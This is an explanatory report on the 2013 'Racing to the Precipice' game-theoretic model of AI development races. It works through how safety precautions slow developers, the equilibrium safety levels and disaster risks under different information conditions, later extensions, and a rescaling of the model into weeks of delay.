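# Nick Bostrom's race model of AI development and the assumption that safety testing slows a project down

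## The claim that careful developers fall behind

An AI race is a contest among companies or states to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), models such a race mathematically. The model rests on the claim that safety precautions slow a developer down. A careful developer spends extra time testing its system and fine-tuning it, that is, training it further to shape how it behaves. A careless developer skips this work, so if the two are otherwise level, the careless one finishes first and the world gets the system with fewer precautions.

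Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, later illustrated the claim with a hypothetical team that needs six more months, after the rest of its AI works, to design, build and test the means of controlling it. In a tight race, a team that takes those six months may lose the lead to "some other less careful developer". Bostrom did not base the six-month figure on any record of how long such work takes.

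If a careful team expects its precautions to make it lose the race, it has a reason to drop some of them, and its rivals have the same reason. The claim therefore combines a point about engineering, that precautions take time, with a point about incentives, that developers who know this will take fewer precautions.

### Who made the model, and what they took for granted

Armstrong is the paper's first author, Bostrom the second and Shulman the third, though people often call the model Bostrom's. All three had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that issued the paper as a technical report in October 2013. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow there, and the journal *AI & Society* had published the paper by July 2015. The printed issue dates from 2016.

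The race model is probably known by Bostrom's name because his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which contains a version of it, reached far more readers than a technical report could. *Superintelligence 28* (2015), a post from an online reading group on the book, quotes the passage, in which a team's performance depends on its capability and on a "penalty term" for its safety precautions. Catalogues have also reinforced the link to Bostrom. For example, the PhilArchive entry for the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), shows an author profile only for him.

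The authors hoped that the model, or variants of it, might help in "planning and regulating" AI and other disruptive technologies. They designed it for AI but thought it would fit any technology race in which whoever finishes first gains a large advantage.

"Racing to the Precipice" assumes that the first AI will be very powerful and will transform the world, so winning the race matters enormously. It cites other people's arguments for this and adds none of its own. It also assumes that an AI-related disaster has a definite probability, which rises the more a team skimps on precautions. It does not address how a disaster might come about or how likely one is for any real system.

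The most important assumption here is that precautions count against a team's score. Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's precautions from its ability, and the team with the highest result builds its AI first. They stipulated this subtraction, which nobody had measured, and that is reasonable for a model meant to explore its consequences.

### Nash equilibrium

Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety the teams end up with by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

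When everyone at a football match is seated, one spectator can see better by standing, though their legs will tire. The people behind can then no longer see, so they stand too, and soon everyone is standing with roughly the view they had before. Almost everyone would prefer the whole crowd seated, but that isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the first person to stand gains by it. Everyone standing is an equilibrium, because anyone who sits down alone loses the view. The crowd doesn't go on to climb onto the seats, as long as a few more inches of height aren't worth the risk of a fall.

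AI teams can reduce their precautions in the same way. Each team cuts a little, the others respond with cuts of their own, and this continues until no team would gain from cutting further. The cuts may stop well before precautions reach zero, because a team that takes none may win the race and then be ruined by a disaster along with everyone else. *Superintelligence 28* notes that if precautions had no benefit, no team would take any, even without a race.

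In the equilibrium described in the 2013 paper's abstract, each team takes "the correct amount of safety precautions." "Correct" here means best for that team given what its rivals are doing, so the outcome can be very dangerous even when every team takes the correct amount.

### How developers build a frontier model

In the 2013 paper, each team builds only one AI. But the companies that make frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, release one model after another, and each goes through several stages.

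The first stage is pretraining. The developer feeds a very large amount of text and other data through a neural network, a program made of layers of connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes a mistake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a November 2024 interview that pretraining used tens of thousands of specialised chips and often took months (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, 2024).

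Fine-tuning, which developers often call post-training, comes next. Much of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. Amodei said that this stage was getting larger and was less of an exact science than pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

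Pre-release testing comes next. At Anthropic, according to Amodei, early partners tried the model to see how good it was, and then staff and outsiders tested it for safety. The outsiders, who included the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, checked in particular whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After that, engineers still had to get the model running efficiently and open it to customers. A developer's own staff can use a model before any customer does, which matters in a race because a model that writes code or runs experiments can help build its successor.

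Safety work happens at almost every one of these points. During pretraining, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the data. During fine-tuning, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests. Testing may show that the model needs more protection than planned. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Some of the work comes only after release. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if one fails, the failure does less damage.

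A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides risk management into design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring, but warns that AI agents, which plan and act on their own towards complex goals, blur the boundaries between these stages. Tests before deployment are a poor guide to how an agent will behave once it is running, so some safety work has to move to the period after release, when it requires money and staff but does not delay the release. A developer that insists on strong assurance beforehand, though, probably faces longer and more realistic tests than it would for a simple chatbot.

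### Which safety work stops the clock

People who plan building projects distinguish jobs that delay the whole project from jobs that don't. Waiting for concrete to set adds days to the project, but painting the doors during that wait adds none.

Much safety work can be done alongside the rest of a model's development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Lex Fridman Podcast that separate teams improve different parts of a model at the same time, each with its own "segment of the relay race", and that the company combines all the improvements in the next model. During the months of pretraining, a safety team can write tests, build filters for dangerous requests and try out fine-tuning methods on older models. This work delays the release only if it falls behind schedule.

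Safety work delays a project when it needs the nearly finished model and the next step has to wait for it. The final round of testing is the clearest example, especially when outside testers need access and time of their own. Repairs cause longer delays because they have side effects. Amodei gave the example of training a model to say "certainly" less often, which ends up changing a hundred other things as well. A developer that finds a fault late and trains it away therefore can't rely on its earlier test results. It has to rerun at least some of the tests, and those may reveal new faults.

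Bostrom's six months belong to this second kind of work. His worry is greatest if a team "can only" invent or install some necessary part of the control mechanism once the rest of the AI is highly developed. The wait shrinks if developers can do most of the work earlier or automate it. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted its safety testing to be automatic and as fast as it could be without losing rigour. He was stating an aim, as the head of a company with an interest in both speed and a reputation for safety, and his statement is not evidence of how long the tests took.

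Fine-tuning is harder than testing to classify as safety work or capability work. It makes a model both better behaved and more useful, and by 2026 it accounted for a growing share of capability gains. A developer that skipped it entirely would finish sooner, but few people would want the product. Only the fine-tuning that a careless rival would leave out counts as time spent on safety, and outsiders can rarely tell how much that is.

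### Four things that "slows a project down" can mean

The most obvious way a careful developer can fall behind is by releasing later. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure of its safety properties. A developer that delays like this loses customers, revenue and whatever it would have learned from users. It doesn't necessarily lose its technical position, because its staff can use the unreleased model and continue working on the next one.

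Delaying a training run hurts that position more. The developer stops making its systems more capable, or delays the next training run, until the safety work has caught up. Bostrom describes this when he writes of a leading developer that needs to pause progress on making its system smarter while it completes the control work. Of the four meanings, this is the closest to the race model, because the developer loses progress towards the finish. In 2026, developers announced that they were postponing releases in some cases and training runs in others.

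Safety can also take more computing. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The safe AI's developer may finish on the same day as its rival and still be behind, because its system gets less done per hour. A company with spare chips can recover some of the lost speed by using more of them, at extra expense. A company without spare chips has to take them from other work, perhaps the next training run, which delays that work.

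Finally, the product may be less capable. A developer might block all advanced questions about microbiology, for example, and turn away honest biologists along with dangerous ones. Bostrom counts both this and slower running as handicaps on performance, and he thinks a developer might have to accept them only until someone finds a method of control that reduces performance less. Whether the developer can wait that long depends on its lead over the next developer.

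The race model uses a single number to represent different effects of safety work, such as later releases, slower capability progress and higher running costs. This simplification is reasonable, but it makes evidence easy to misuse. A six-month wait before a release does not show that the developer fell six months behind in capability, and an AI system that costs more to run may still have been released on time.

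Many delays have nothing to do with safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* (2024) reported that the model, due that year, no longer had a release date. The article did not attribute the delay to safety, and it also mentioned reports of delays and disappointing results at OpenAI and Google. Counting every late model as a delay caused by caution would greatly overestimate how much caution slows developers down.

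### Two separate questions

Armstrong and colleagues work out what follows if safety precautions slow a project down. Their reasoning can be correct even if every real precaution turns out to cause little delay. Game theory cannot determine how long the delay is, which has to be learned from evidence such as test schedules, computing bills and release dates.

Some precautions might help a developer move ahead. *Superintelligence 28* reproduces comments by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubted that the simple model would fit reality well and saw its main value in probing assumptions and prompting richer models. He suggested that customers might reward companies that behave responsibly, and that AI that works closely with people over long periods might need to be safe to be any good. His argument is strongest for faults that customers notice, such as unreliable answers. It is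 much weaker for the rare catastrophic failures that the race model is about, because no customer sees them before they happen.

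## How the 2013 race model works

The race model is a game that n teams play once. Each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI. Each team's c is drawn independently from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

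The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI succeeds. A winner with s = 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because the losers never finish an AI.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that succeeds gets 1, a team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, pointed out that the same payoffs would suit dangerous bioengineering, where a rival's success might still bring everyone some of the health and wealth, and a failure might cause a plague.

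Suppose team A has capability 0.8, team B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.4. If A chooses a safety level of s = 0.5 and B chooses s = 0.2, then A scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and B scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. B wins, but its AI has an 80% chance of ending in disaster, so B's expected payoff is 0.2. B would have done better by letting the more careful A win, which would have given B an expected payoff of (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.3.

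µ determines how much cutting precautions can help a team. Since s never exceeds 1, a team that drops every precaution gains at most one point of score. If µ is 10, two teams are usually more than one point apart, and then the weaker one can't catch up even with no precautions. If µ is 0.5, teams are always less than one point apart, so any team can overtake a fully careful rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes µ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

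How much care the teams take also depends on what they know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for teams that know nobody's capability, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's.

### Nobody knows any capability

In the model, a team may not know its own capability, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the real state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew what people and resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. This probably describes today's developers less well, since they can compare their released models with those of their rivals.

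Teams that know nothing are in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε while the others keep theirs at s.

The cut helps the team only if its capability is less than ε below the best rival's. The probability of this is ε/µ, regardless of the number of teams. Winning in place of an equally careful rival raises the team's expected payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of es. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore ε × es/µ.

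The cut hurts the team if it was going to win anyway, because its AI is now more likely to fail. That costs ε × 1/n. At the equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), and it reaches zero once µ is as large as en. A crowded race is more dangerous in this model because an extra team reduces the expected harm to each team from cutting safety without changing the benefit. Each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

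### Each team knows only its own capability

Armstrong and colleagues call this case private information. A team with capability x now chooses a safety level s(x) that depends on x. They assume that more capable teams end up with higher scores, because a team would otherwise do better by discarding some of its capability. The most capable team then always wins, so a team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals fall below x, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

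Again a team considers a cut of ε. It would overtake any rival whose score is higher by less than ε, and how many rivals that catches depends on how closely the scores bunch together. If precautions rise with capability at the rate s′(x), scores rise at the rate 1 − s′(x), so the cut overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) higher. The chance that the best rival lies in that small gap is

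ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′(x))µⁿ⁻¹).

Multiplying by es(x) gives the expected benefit, and the cost is ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting them equal and cancelling leaves e(n − 1)s(x)/(1 − s′(x)) = x. A straight line through zero satisfies this equation:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. A strong team can take more precautions because it will probably win even with them. A weak team takes few because it wins only if its rival is even weaker, so it rarely faces the risk it creates by skipping them.

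When teams know their own strength, even the most capable team possible takes no more precautions than every team takes when nobody knows any team's strength. The largest possible value of s(x) is µ/(en − e + 1), and en − e + 1 is never smaller than en, because e is at most 1. Strong teams therefore don't take extra care that would offset the reduced care of weak teams.

### Everyone knows every capability

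With public information, only the two most capable teams matter. Call the gap between them ∆. The weaker of the two can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than ∆, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − ∆, where s is the leader's safety level. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as s − ∆ is no larger than (1 − e)s, which is the same as saying that s is no larger than ∆/e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without inviting an attack on its lead:

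s = ∆/e, or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

If team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, and their enmity is 0.4, the capability gap is 0.2 and A therefore chooses a safety level of s = 0.5. The 2013 paper doesn't state what the second team does, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give its safety level as 1 − e times the leader's, which is 0.3 for B. Both teams then score 0.3, and A wins. If A took any more care, B would overtake it. B could also win by taking less care, but its AI would then be too risky to be worth having.

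At full enmity, the second team takes no precautions because it gets nothing from the leader's success. The leader can then take precautions only up to the size of its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of s = 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

### The risk of disaster

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by averaging the winner's chance of causing a disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have.

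| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own (x) | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | ∆/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

The formulas for small µ come from two averages. Among n teams, the highest capability averages nµ/(n + 1), and the gap between the best two averages µ/(n + 1). Putting these into the safety levels for private and public information, respectively, and subtracting each result from 1 gives the risks. (The paper prints the numerator in the private case as µn, which is easy to misread as a power but means n times µ.) The formulas for larger µ are more complicated because some winners reach the maximum safety level,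 s = 1.

Some worked values, rounded to the nearest per cent:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These percentages depend on assumed values of µ and e, which nobody has measured for a real race, so they are not forecasts. The table is useful for comparing one row or column with another, and Armstrong and colleagues draw four findings from these comparisons.

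### Capability and enmity

Risk falls as µ, the importance of ability in deciding who wins, rises, regardless of what the teams know about each other's abilities. With two teams at full enmity, raising µ from 1 to 3 eliminates the risk when no team knows any team's ability, including its own, and cuts it from 67% to 30% when every team knows all the teams' abilities. As µ approaches zero, ability hardly affects who wins, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

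Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change µ, since the technology largely determines it. They suggested steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

Lower enmity also reduces risk, and "Racing to the Precipice" suggests there is more room to act here. It proposes building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Such coordination might even let teams agree to take more care than they would at the Nash equilibrium.

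Bova and colleagues worked out one such arrangement, a windfall clause, under which developers pledge a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it affects the teams' choices in the same way as lower enmity. In their example of two firms with µ = 2 and e = 0.5, the firms gain by pledging the entire prize, provided they consider the donations no more than 40% as bad as a disaster. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to enforce, since a company rich enough to owe the money might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

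How much lower enmity reduces the risk depends on what the teams know. With two teams and µ = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero with no information and from 67% to 42% with public information, but only from 67% to 56% with private information. As enmity shrinks toward zero with two teams and µ = 0.5, the risk disappears in the first two cases but settles at 67% with private information.

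Teams with almost no rivalry still run such a risk because a team of modest ability can't safely be the only careful one. If it takes more precautions, it may lose to a team that is even weaker and therefore even more reckless, which it would consider a worse outcome. Public information removes this problem because the leader can see how much caution it can afford without losing its lead.

### More teams

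Extra teams generally make the race more dangerous. At full enmity and µ = 3, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 30% to 54% with public information, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. With no information, the risk rises from zero to 40%.

With private information, extra teams raise the risk only when µ is low, and lower it when µ is high enough. At e = 0.5, the effect reverses at a µ of about 3.8. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at µ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% at µ = 5. Only weak teams take risks, and when µ is high, only those very weak compared with the rest of the range cut safety. The more teams there are, the less likely such a team is to be the best of them.

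Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge, which reduces the number of teams and probably enmity as well. They didn't recommend breaking teams up, because that would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget how capable the others were.

### The danger of knowing too much

Bostrom and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. The risk is always lowest when the teams have no information, except where it is already zero. They call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge.

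In this model, teams learning their own capability never lowers the risk, but also learning the capabilities of other teams can raise or lower it.

At full enmity, knowing the other teams' capabilities does not affect the risk when µ is 1 or less, but increases it when µ is greater than 1. With two teams and µ = 10, the risk is about 10% with public information and about 1% with private information. When information is private, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. The probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ, where n is the number of teams. When information is public, a winner can be dangerous if it has just one close rival, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

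At lower enmity, public information can be safer than private information. With two teams at µ = e = 0.5, the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Under the model's formulas, public information is safer whenever µ is no larger than e and e is below 1. For two teams at e = 0.5, it stays safer until µ reaches about 1.67. The 2013 paper's abstract is therefore too sweeping when it says that the danger increases the more teams know about each other, though the body of the paper describes the exception.

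Armstrong and colleagues therefore advised teams to share more of what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They added that secrecy can damage trust, which makes it harder to reach agreements that would reduce enmity.

### Putting luck into the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. This is a strong assumption, because in research a weaker team may find the right idea first by luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption and find that the danger of public information mostly depends on it.

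Their model has two states racing to build a powerful military technology, with the same payoffs and the same subtraction of precautions from capability. The difference is that a higher score only makes victory more likely. The probability that a state wins is

exp(m × own score) / (exp(m × own score) + exp(m × rival's score)),

where exp is the exponential function and m, which they call decisiveness, measures how little luck matters. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the 2013 model for two teams.

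Luck matters most when two teams know that they are equally capable. In the 2013 model, neither team then takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. With luck in the race, cutting precautions by ε raises a team's chance of winning by only about mε/4. Balancing this against the added risk gives a precaution level of s = 2/(me), capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, both teams choose s = 0.37 at m = 6. If there is enough luck to bring m down to about 2.2 or less, they take full precautions, which eliminates the risk of disaster.

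Adding luck reduces risk more slowly under private information. The risk there comes mostly from weak teams that are some distance from their rivals. A little luck barely changes these teams' chances, so it gives them less reason to become more careful. For µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private information is the riskiest case when m is below about 6, and public information is the riskiest when m is above it. Complete ignorance is never riskier than private information, and as m approaches zero, the risk teams take falls to zero in all three cases.

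How much extra danger openness adds depends on the choice of µ and enmity. At the values plotted in the 2013 paper, its formulas give a risk of about 49% for both private and public information when there is no luck, so the extra danger nearly vanishes again. The paper also gives a condition for when public information is riskier in the limit of no luck, µ > ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e), in which the cube appears to be a slip for a square. At e = 0.5 and µ = 2, for example, the formulas give a risk of 23% with public information and 19% with private information, which the condition with the cube would rule out.

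Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude in *Information in risky technology races*, a plain-language summary of their work, that there is "no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive." They mean the hazard of revealing capabilities to rivals. But teams that learn their own capability still become more dangerous in their model, as they do in the 2013 model.

### How decisive is a real race?

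The practical advice depends on m, and nobody knows how to measure it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is low when a technology is new and researchers are still searching for something that works, and high when the technology is an iteration of an existing one. If they are right, m would be low early in a race and rise towards the end. Openness would then be safest early on and become more dangerous as the stakes became clear.

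They illustrate the change with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the British and American governments were much more certain that a bomb was feasible and of how long it would take to build. Funding rose sharply, and the United States later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but growing wartime urgency would also explain much of it.

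Emery-Xu and colleagues' cases on information are weaker evidence. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think better information would have prevented this race. Their opposite example is the space race, in which the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that a close rival was ahead and pushed it to speed up. Both accounts are plausible, but they chose these cases to illustrate the model, and the main danger of a missile build-up was war rather than an accident caused by skipped precautions.

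They also argue that the 2013 model's predictions failed for AI itself, because leading laboratories regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety. That goes too far, since the model predicts no precautions only in extreme cases, such as an exact tie, and allows plenty of safety work if µ is high or enmity is low. The laboratories' behaviour shows that they weren't in one of those extreme cases, but it doesn't show whether luck was the reason.

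### Risks from the losers, and from secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues also question the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing team may also run dangerous tests. In an extended version of their model, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's precautions and the loser's. The more weight the loser has, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each team suffers less from its own carelessness. With no information, no luck, full enmity and µ = 1, giving the two teams equal weight lowers their precautions from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk from 50% to 75%. Weak teams sometimes become more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose, but not enough to offset the added risk.

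Another objection is that every team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once and keeps it until the end. A commenter in *AI arms race* doubted for this reason that learning one's own capability is dangerous, since a laboratory's leaders might sharply increase their precautions if they came to believe their work threatened everyone. That would weaken the half of the information finding that Emery-Xu and colleagues did not overturn. This is a guess about how people would behave, though, and leaders who were frightened of their own work might be just as frightened of a less careful rival.

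Because each team chooses only once, the 2013 model also leaves no room for teams to watch each other and respond, a difference *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes from its own model. The 2013 model therefore can't capture a harm that secrecy does when teams can respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models firms that adjust their speed as the race goes on, finds that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

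## How much speed safety must cost for the careful to lose

The race model does not include time, although people usually describe the race in those terms. Armstrong and colleagues mention duration only in their conclusion, where they describe teams in a race that "takes some time" lowering their precautions step by step.

The careful team's delay enters only through the minus sign in the score, c − s. Its size depends on µ, which is an awkward number to argue about, because µ measures the range of ability while people mostly disagree about the delay. Dividing every capability by µ gets around this. Capabilities then run from 0 to 1, and the score becomes

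c − ks, with k = 1/µ.

Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order, so the model's results still hold. The new number k is how far total safety sets a team back, as a fraction of the gap between the most and least capable teams possible. At k = 1, the most capable team possible, taking every precaution, only ties with the least capable team possible, taking none.

This report rescales Armstrong and colleagues' score and applies their formulas to invented inputs to get the percentages and weeks below. For two teams at full enmity, the probability of disaster is as follows.

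| Speed cost of safety, k | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

With the same hostile teams, the model can thus predict almost no danger or a probable catastrophe, depending on how much safety work slows a team, which nobody has measured. Up to k = 0.5, the private-information risk is 4k²/3, so halving the slowdown cuts the risk to a quarter. The public-information risk is k − k²/3 up to k = 1, so when k is small, halving the slowdown roughly halves the risk.

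When k = 0.1, a team with private information takes every precaution if its capability is above 0.2. The winner skimps only if both teams fall below that level, which happens in 4% of races, and the average risk in those races is one in three. With public information, the leader skimps whenever its rival is within 0.1 of it. This happens in 19% of races, where the average risk is slightly over half. With five teams, the overall risk falls to 0.5% under private information and rises to 22% under public information.

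### Who wins

In equilibrium, the most capable team wins, and no rival is more careful. With private information, more capable teams take more precautions. At k = 1 and full enmity, for example, a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with capability 0.6 chooses 0.3. Subtracting safety level from capability gives scores of 0.4 and 0.3, so the first team wins. With no information, all teams are equally careful.

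With public information, the leader wins again, but its safety level is its lead divided by ke, so a less careful rival just behind it forces it to drop most of its precautions. If a disaster happens, the leader causes it, even though it would have preferred to be careful.

This is different from Bostrom's picture of a team that stops for its control work and loses its lead to someone less careful. For that to happen, the careful team has to hold its safety level fixed whatever its rivals do, perhaps because its founders insist on it or its government requires it. Take two teams whose capabilities come from the same range, one of them more careful by d. The careful team wins only if it is more capable by at least kd, which has probability

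(1 − kd)²/2, as long as kd is no more than 1.

With d = 0.5, the careful team wins 12.5% of the time at k = 1 and 45% of the time at k = 0.1. So a careful team that refuses to compromise usually loses if safety slows it down a lot, but has close to an even chance if safety slows it down only a little.

Even as k approaches zero, a team that takes every precaution can win at best half of its races against an equally able team that takes none. Reducing how much precautions slow a project leaves teams that respond to incentives with no reason to skip them, but it does little about a team that doesn't believe in the danger.

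Bostrom expected that a large enough pool of competitors near the frontier would contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If one such team races four fully careful ones, with all five abilities drawn from the same range, the careless team wins 30% of the time at k = 0.1, compared with 20% by ability alone. At k = 1 it always wins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly argue that if developers judge safety differently, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the best humans at nearly all mental work. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of these programmes. Most of the 72 were probably too far behind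 for any carelessness to matter, and the calculation above applies only to teams with a real chance of winning.

### The same race in weeks

To turn k into time, suppose that the most capable team possible would finish 26 weeks before the least capable one if neither took precautions, and that total safety would add 6 weeks. Then k is 6/26, or about 0.23. With two teams at full enmity, the risk is 0% with no information, 7% with private information and 21% with public information.

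Two teams from this range are on average a little under nine weeks apart, so a typical leader can afford all six weeks of safety work and still finish first. The trouble is in the 41% of races where the gap is under six weeks. With public information, the leader's safety level is then

lead in weeks / (e × weeks that total safety takes).

A leader two weeks ahead of a bitter rival takes a third of the full precautions and runs a 67% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it can take two thirds of the precautions.

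The risk of disaster is sensitive both to how long total safety takes and to the range of the teams' capabilities, set here at 26 weeks of work. With two teams, if total safety takes 3 weeks instead of 6, the risk falls to 2% when each team knows only its own capability and to 11% when every team's capability is public. If it takes 12 weeks, those risks rise to 28% and 39%. Bostrom's hypothetical six months of control work equals the 26-week range (k = 1), which makes the risk at least 50% whatever the teams know. With five teams and six weeks of safety work, the risk is 13% when teams don't know even their own capability, 28% when each knows only its own, and 43% when all capabilities are public.

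Safety work adds to k only the weeks by which it delays the finish, so work done alongside the rest of the project adds nothing. The 26 weeks are just as hard to estimate, because they represent the whole range of ability that a team might turn out to have, and comparing released models shows only where a few developers are at one moment.

The formula c − ks is also a simplification because it is linear. Under it, the last tenth of safety slows a team as much as the first, which is unlikely if teams do the most useful tests first. If the delay instead rises with the square of the safety level, the first half of the safety takes a quarter of the time. A leader two weeks ahead of a bitter rival could then reach a safety level of 0.58 instead of 0.33, and its risk would fall from 67% to 42%. Bostrom later leaned towards a curve of this kind. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*,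 a magazine summary of his more recent work, he expects safety to improve fastest just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly, and more slowly after that. He therefore favours a short pause at that point, perhaps of weeks to months. If he is right, a modest lead may give a team enough time to achieve most of the available safety.

### What a lead can buy

Bostrom's writing on AI races is largely about how far ahead one project is of its rivals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) he expected collaboration between rival projects to make progress safer and slower, and to lead them to share more ideas about safety.

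His 2017 paper on openness describes a lead as slack that a developer can use to finish its control work or to run a safe system that performs worse. Bostrom thought the developer might also use the time to build enough global coordination to stop others from ever launching more efficient but less desirable AI.

He worried that openness would remove this slack. If everyone has the same algorithms and source code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and leads shrink. In terms of k, openness increases the relative delay from safety work, even though no test takes longer. If sharing narrowed the 26-week range to 13, six weeks of safety work would take up twice as large a fraction of it, and the risks would rise as much as if the range had stayed at 26 weeks and the work took 12. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods, which has the opposite effect because a rival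 can copy a finished method instead of spending weeks inventing it.

Others have used the argument to call for going faster. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too." He wanted the United States to get well ahead of China and then, if necessary, "cash in" part of its lead to do extra safety work at the critical moment.

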